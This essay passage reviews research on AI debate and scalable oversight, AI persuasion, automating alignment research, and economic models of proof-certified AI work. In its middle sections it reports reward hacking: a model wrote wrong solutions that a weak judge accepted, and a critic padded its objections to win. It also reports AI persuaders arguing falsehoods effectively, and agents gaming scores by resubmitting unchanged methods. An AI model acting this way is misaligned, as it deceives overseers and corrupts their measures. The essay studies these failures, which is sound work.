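Early experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had AI systems debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judges answer alone.

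Consultancy is an easy standard to beat, because experimenters usually tell the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. Comparing judges' accuracy with and without a debate is more informative. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic.

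| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI systems | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People probably did improve, but their accuracy of 57.6 percent is only a little better than tossing a coin. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. People whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75 percent of the time. A funder could choose to act only on such confident verdicts, but that would leave more than 70 percent of the questions unanswered.

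Weak judges may do better with a less competitive format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest AI judges did better with this format than with debate, while stronger ones did slightly worse.

Debate is also meant for training, where an AI system has thousands of chances to find a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic added, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and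 77.3 percent when a program rewarded correct answers directly.

The critic soon exploited a weakness too, writing longer and longer objections until the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws.

The researchers could measure all of this only because they knew the right answers. A funder choosing among research projects has no known answers to check against, so a judge could become less reliable without anyone noticing. The mathematics results are encouraging about training but provide little evidence about whether a judge can recognize a promising research direction.

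### Judges who can be persuaded

All four checks depend on a judge whose opinion an AI system might change for the wrong reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports experiments on how well AI systems change people's opinions. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity.

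Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and when the experimenters held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, this fell to about 12 and their lead over coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel deceived by a persuader who made more false claims. After a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a funder who has to decide this week can't wait for it to fade.

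*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if the listener was unsure. They were less persuasive when arguing for a falsehood if the listener was already confident of the truth. People who need advice about research are usually unsure, so they may have little protection against false advice.

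In both studies, the listener heard from one persuader with no opponent, as in consultancy. An opponent might help a great deal. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. But their judges had quotations that a program had verified, which are much firmer evidence than opinions about a project's prospects. Word limits would reduce the advantage of saying more, though they would also cut short honest explanations.

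### Which alignment research people can evaluate

If these checks work better for some kinds of research than others, people could start with the kinds that are easier to check. Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes this for alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both. For example, a researcher who claims to have made a model more honest can measure how often it lies before and after the change. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual alignment research, which would include deciding what should count as evidence that a model has no hidden goals, a question that no experiment answers directly.

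Under his plan, AI systems would first do a huge amount of the research that people can evaluate. Much of this research would develop better ways to judge AI systems' work, both by examining the finished product and by studying the system that produced it. Carlsmith's examples of the second approach include making models' reasoning more transparent and detecting whether they are secretly working against their developers. People would then use the improved methods to judge conceptual research.

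The first stage has begun. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce measurable alignment failures. Their best method for reducing deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But people had already chosen the failures and learned to measure them. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress more than Carlsmith allows, which would make it hard to finish the first stage without some of the second.

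*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even AI systems with no wish to deceive anyone could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. The paper says this could happen because alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how to divide resources between research directions.

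Measurement also requires judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does, so researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in tests. An experiment might show that the funder's new lie detector catches 95 percent of the lies that researchers instructed a model to tell. Somebody would still have to judge whether the detector would catch a model that lied for reasons of its own.

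## How much of the value the checkable parts recover

A machine can certify parts of a research project, such as calculations, deductions and programs, but not the whole project. People could give those parts to a proof-only AI system and do the rest themselves. How much they would gain depends on how the parts combine. In one simple model, the parts are done one after another, so the gain depends on how long each takes. In another, a failure in any part can ruin the result.

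### Speeding up part of a project

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go into checkable components and 20 into choosing the question and interpreting the results. An AI system that does the checkable components ten times as fast cuts the 80 hours to 8. The project then takes 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if a share s of the work goes k times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

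1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about multiprocessor computers in 1967. Even an infinitely fast AI system would leave the 20 hours of judgment, so the project can never go more than five times as fast. Once the checkable components take only 8 hours, a tool that halved the time for judgment would save 10 hours, more than any further speed-up of the rest could.

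Certification also takes time, because somebody has to write each specification and confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Suppose this takes an hour for each piece of checkable work. If the 80 hours come in two long blocks, the project takes 30 hours. If they come in sixteen short pieces with decisions in between, it takes 44, and the speed-up falls to 2.3. Research often alternates between calculating and deciding, so it is closer to the second case. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary jobs, where AI does less of the work if the steps that suit it are scattered among others.

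The formula also assumes that people wait while the AI system works. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in its *February 2026 progress report* that many software developers now use agents on several tasks at once. A researcher who did the same would need only her own 20 hours for each project, so she could finish five times as many. She would reach the ceiling without an infinitely fast AI system, but she could not exceed it.

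### Multiplying the quality of each part

Working faster doesn't help if the result is worthless. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production that involves several tasks, any of which workers can get wrong. The product has its full value only if every task succeeds. The theory is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (encyclopedia article *O-Ring Theory*).

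In a simple version of the model, each part of a project has a quality between 0 and 1, and the project's value is the product of these qualities. Suppose there are four parts: choosing the question, making it precise, carrying out the analysis and interpreting the result. If each has a quality of 0.8, the project achieves 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of its potential value. A proof that makes the analysis perfect raises this to 51 percent. If the question is irrelevant and has a quality of 0, the project has no value however good the other parts are, even if the proof is flawless.

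Certifying one part also makes improvements to the others more valuable. Raising the quality of the question from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5.1 percentage points when the quality of the analysis is 0.8, and 6.4 points when the analysis is perfect.

The value rises further if people spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. Suppose she has eight hours for the four parts of the project, and each part's quality is the number of hours she spends on it divided by four. Two hours on each gives a value of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If a machine does the analysis perfectly and she still spends two hours on each of the other parts, the value doubles to 12.5 percent. If she also divides the two saved hours equally among those parts, it rises to about 30 percent. In this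 example, most of the gain comes from the extra time for judgment.

Multiplication is a strong assumption for research, because somebody else can reinterpret a sound analysis years later, and a proof of a dull theorem may contain a useful lemma. But the model correctly implies that perfecting one part leaves the faults in the others. For example, fixing the spreadsheet in the study of public debt and growth would have changed the result only slightly.

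### Trying many directions instead of choosing one

Both models treat the choice of direction as a fixed part of the work. A supporter of proof-only systems could reply that people choose so carefully only because a wrong choice could waste 80 hours. If an attempt costs a few dollars, people can try every plausible direction and discard the failures.

This challenges the ceiling in the first model, because the 20 hours of judgment may shrink. It also challenges an assumption behind the second model, that several less skilled workers can't replace one highly skilled worker, because repeated attempts can make up for poor judgment. If a researcher picks a good direction only one time in five, the chance that she finds at least one in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

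She still has to recognize the good direction when she sees the results. A proof checker will discard every invalid proof, but it will keep valid proofs of useless theorems. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 certified results, ten of which are important, and a person needs two hours to judge each one. Finding the ten takes 2,000 hours, or 200 hours per important result, even if the proofs take no time to produce. Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

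The attempts also have to differ. If an AI system makes the same mistaken assumption in all ten, the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

Discarding failures works only if people notice them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* contrasts researchers who find no solution, who know they have failed and can keep looking, with those who accept a solution with an undetected error and stop. More attempts could make an undetected error more likely, because a reviewer who picks the most convincing of 100 answers may be picking the one with the best-hidden mistake.

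### More code but few extra releases

Software is a good place to test these ideas, because programmers have used AI heavily for years and their work passes through stages that researchers can count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: tools that complete lines of code, supervised agents, and agents that work alone.

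| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. By the speed-up formula, 17.3 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases would mean that writing code had been only about a quarter of the work. But some share would fit almost any such pair of numbers, so this does not test the formula. The location of the drops between stages is better evidence. In Demirer and colleagues' account, agents can do everything up to a pull request but play no part in the last two stages, and one of the sharpest drops comes just where their work ends.

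Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a more general formula. It includes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When the elasticity is 0.5, their formula has the same form as the speed-up formula. They estimate 0.25, so extra code helps even less. If code had a weight of 0.8 in the next stage of work, an unlimited supply would raise that stage's output by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5 at an elasticity of 0.5. This calculation holds human effort at later stages fixed, so developers who spent their saved time reviewing would do better.

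The effect seems to shrink further once software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

Nearly all of this depends on comparing developers who chose to adopt AI with developers who had not. A developer about to start a big project may be more likely to try a new tool. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and ran the same comparison on tools without AI.

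The 30 percent figure is based on code that came without proofs, so people had to review it. If review is the main cause of delay, certified code might be released much faster, and the figure would be too pessimistic. But a proof would not help a developer decide which program to write or give anyone a reason to download it.

### Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

Tests are weaker than proofs, but a machine can run them without human judgment. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

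Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the agents' pass rate on the automatic tests was about 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of those changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

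An earlier experiment shows what kinds of work the tests missed. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks, and 38 percent of its attempts passed the tests that human programmers had written. METR's staff examined 15 submissions closely and found none that was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these had the following faults:

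- All four came without adequate tests of their own.
- Three had poor documentation.
- Three broke rules about formatting or data types.
- Two had other problems of code quality.
- One did not carry out its main function correctly.

A proof would help with some of these faults. It can cover every input to a program, while a test tries only some, so a complete specification would have exposed the submission that did not work. Simple programs can already detect bad formatting, but no proof can show that a stranger will understand the documentation.

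METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed the tests, while the original programmers took an average of 78 minutes per task. If those figures are right, an agent that produced such code instantly would make the job about three times as fast, even though METR's reviewers rejected every one of these submissions. This estimate is very rough and is based on four submissions.

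Both experiments used models that are now old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each agent only one attempt. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers, and better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the faults. Hyrax (2026) reports a best score of 13.4 percent on the most difficult tasks in FrontierCode, a newer and harder benchmark that uses maintainers' criteria. But that score alone does not distinguish broken code from working code that was hard to maintain.

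### Open questions given to agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting that new data no longer resemble the data a model was designed for. The agents had much less to go on than programmers, who usually start with a description of the problem they have to fix.

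Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing, and saw little that was new. Kremer's model predicts this result when one part of a project is excellent and others are poor.

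The agents also had enough money to search widely but made poor use of it. Their first hypotheses seemed reasonable to the authors and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up after weak negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Being able to afford many attempts helps little if the person or system running the search discards promising directions along with bad ones.

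Each agent could ask another AI system to review its draft. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A search that kept only drafts the reviewer recommended accepting would have discarded both papers. But since both were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

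A proof assistant would have blocked at least one of the mistakes. After six hand-designed signals failed to detect changes in the data, an agent concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "proof by example". A proof assistant would not accept that inference. The agent could have certified only that those six signals had failed, which is true but does not settle whether another hand-designed signal could work.

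Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. But they point out that progress in AI may not depend on open-ended questions like these.

### Agents with a score to improve

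Agents do much better when they have a target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

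The scoring rule resembles Kremer's model. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a method closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40 percent, but the geometric mean would be zero. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

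The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 an hour each, running five agents for that long would cost about $130, not counting the computing power for training, while paying one researcher for eight hours costs $1,200.

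The contest favoured the agents, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out. For three of the seven kinds of behaviour, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scores, each affected by chance. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would typically be more than 2.5 standard errors above the average. A series of simulated conversations is a fairer test, because Chen and colleagues did not use it to select methods. The agents' methods improved behaviour there too in almost every case.

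The best evidence that automated search can replace some research judgment comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran 30 searches that began with a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, even though the agents' ideas were not very varied. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach.

But the agents depended on the measures people had chosen for them. When they tried to improve only one benchmark, their method did not generalize. Chen and colleagues also point out that an agent has nothing to improve if nobody has found a failure or built a benchmark for it.

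Slow tests limit how many methods a search can try. With 30 minutes of training for each method, five agents can make at most 480 attempts in 48 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had been working for two days, they could make only five attempts in that time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect slower progress on such failures. They suggest training AI systems to predict which attempts are worth making, which would bring back the problem of choosing a direction.

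The agents' scores were estimates rather than proofs. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. This would fail with a proof checker, which returns the same result for the same file every time. But a checker can only be used where there is a theorem to prove, and nobody has written one that captures "this model does not deceive people".

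### An experiment with certified work

None of these studies required the AI systems to submit proofs, so the results don't directly measure the value of a proof-only system. The figures could understate it, because certified work needs less review and people can build on it with more confidence. They could also overstate it, because the studies let the AI systems use untested assumptions, rough measurements and ordinary prose, which a gatekeeper would reject.

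A better experiment would give research groups similar questions. Some groups would work without AI, and each of the others would be randomly assigned one of two AI systems. The systems would have the same abilities, but one could release only outputs with valid proofs. The organizers would count every hour people spent, including time writing specifications. Experts who did not know which system a group had used would grade the findings.

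Such an experiment could also show which account of research is most accurate. If the speed-up formula describes research well, groups with the proof-only system should finish more projects of about the same quality, and the gain should depend on how much of their time had gone into checkable work. If the quality of a question multiplies the value of the work done on it, the groups that already choose good questions should benefit most. If quick search can replace judgment, groups that choose poor questions should catch up, provided they can recognize a good result.

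The organizers would need many groups, because experts often disagree about the quality of research. They would also have to pick questions whose answers people can assess within a year or two, which would exclude much of the research and advice that might have decisive value.
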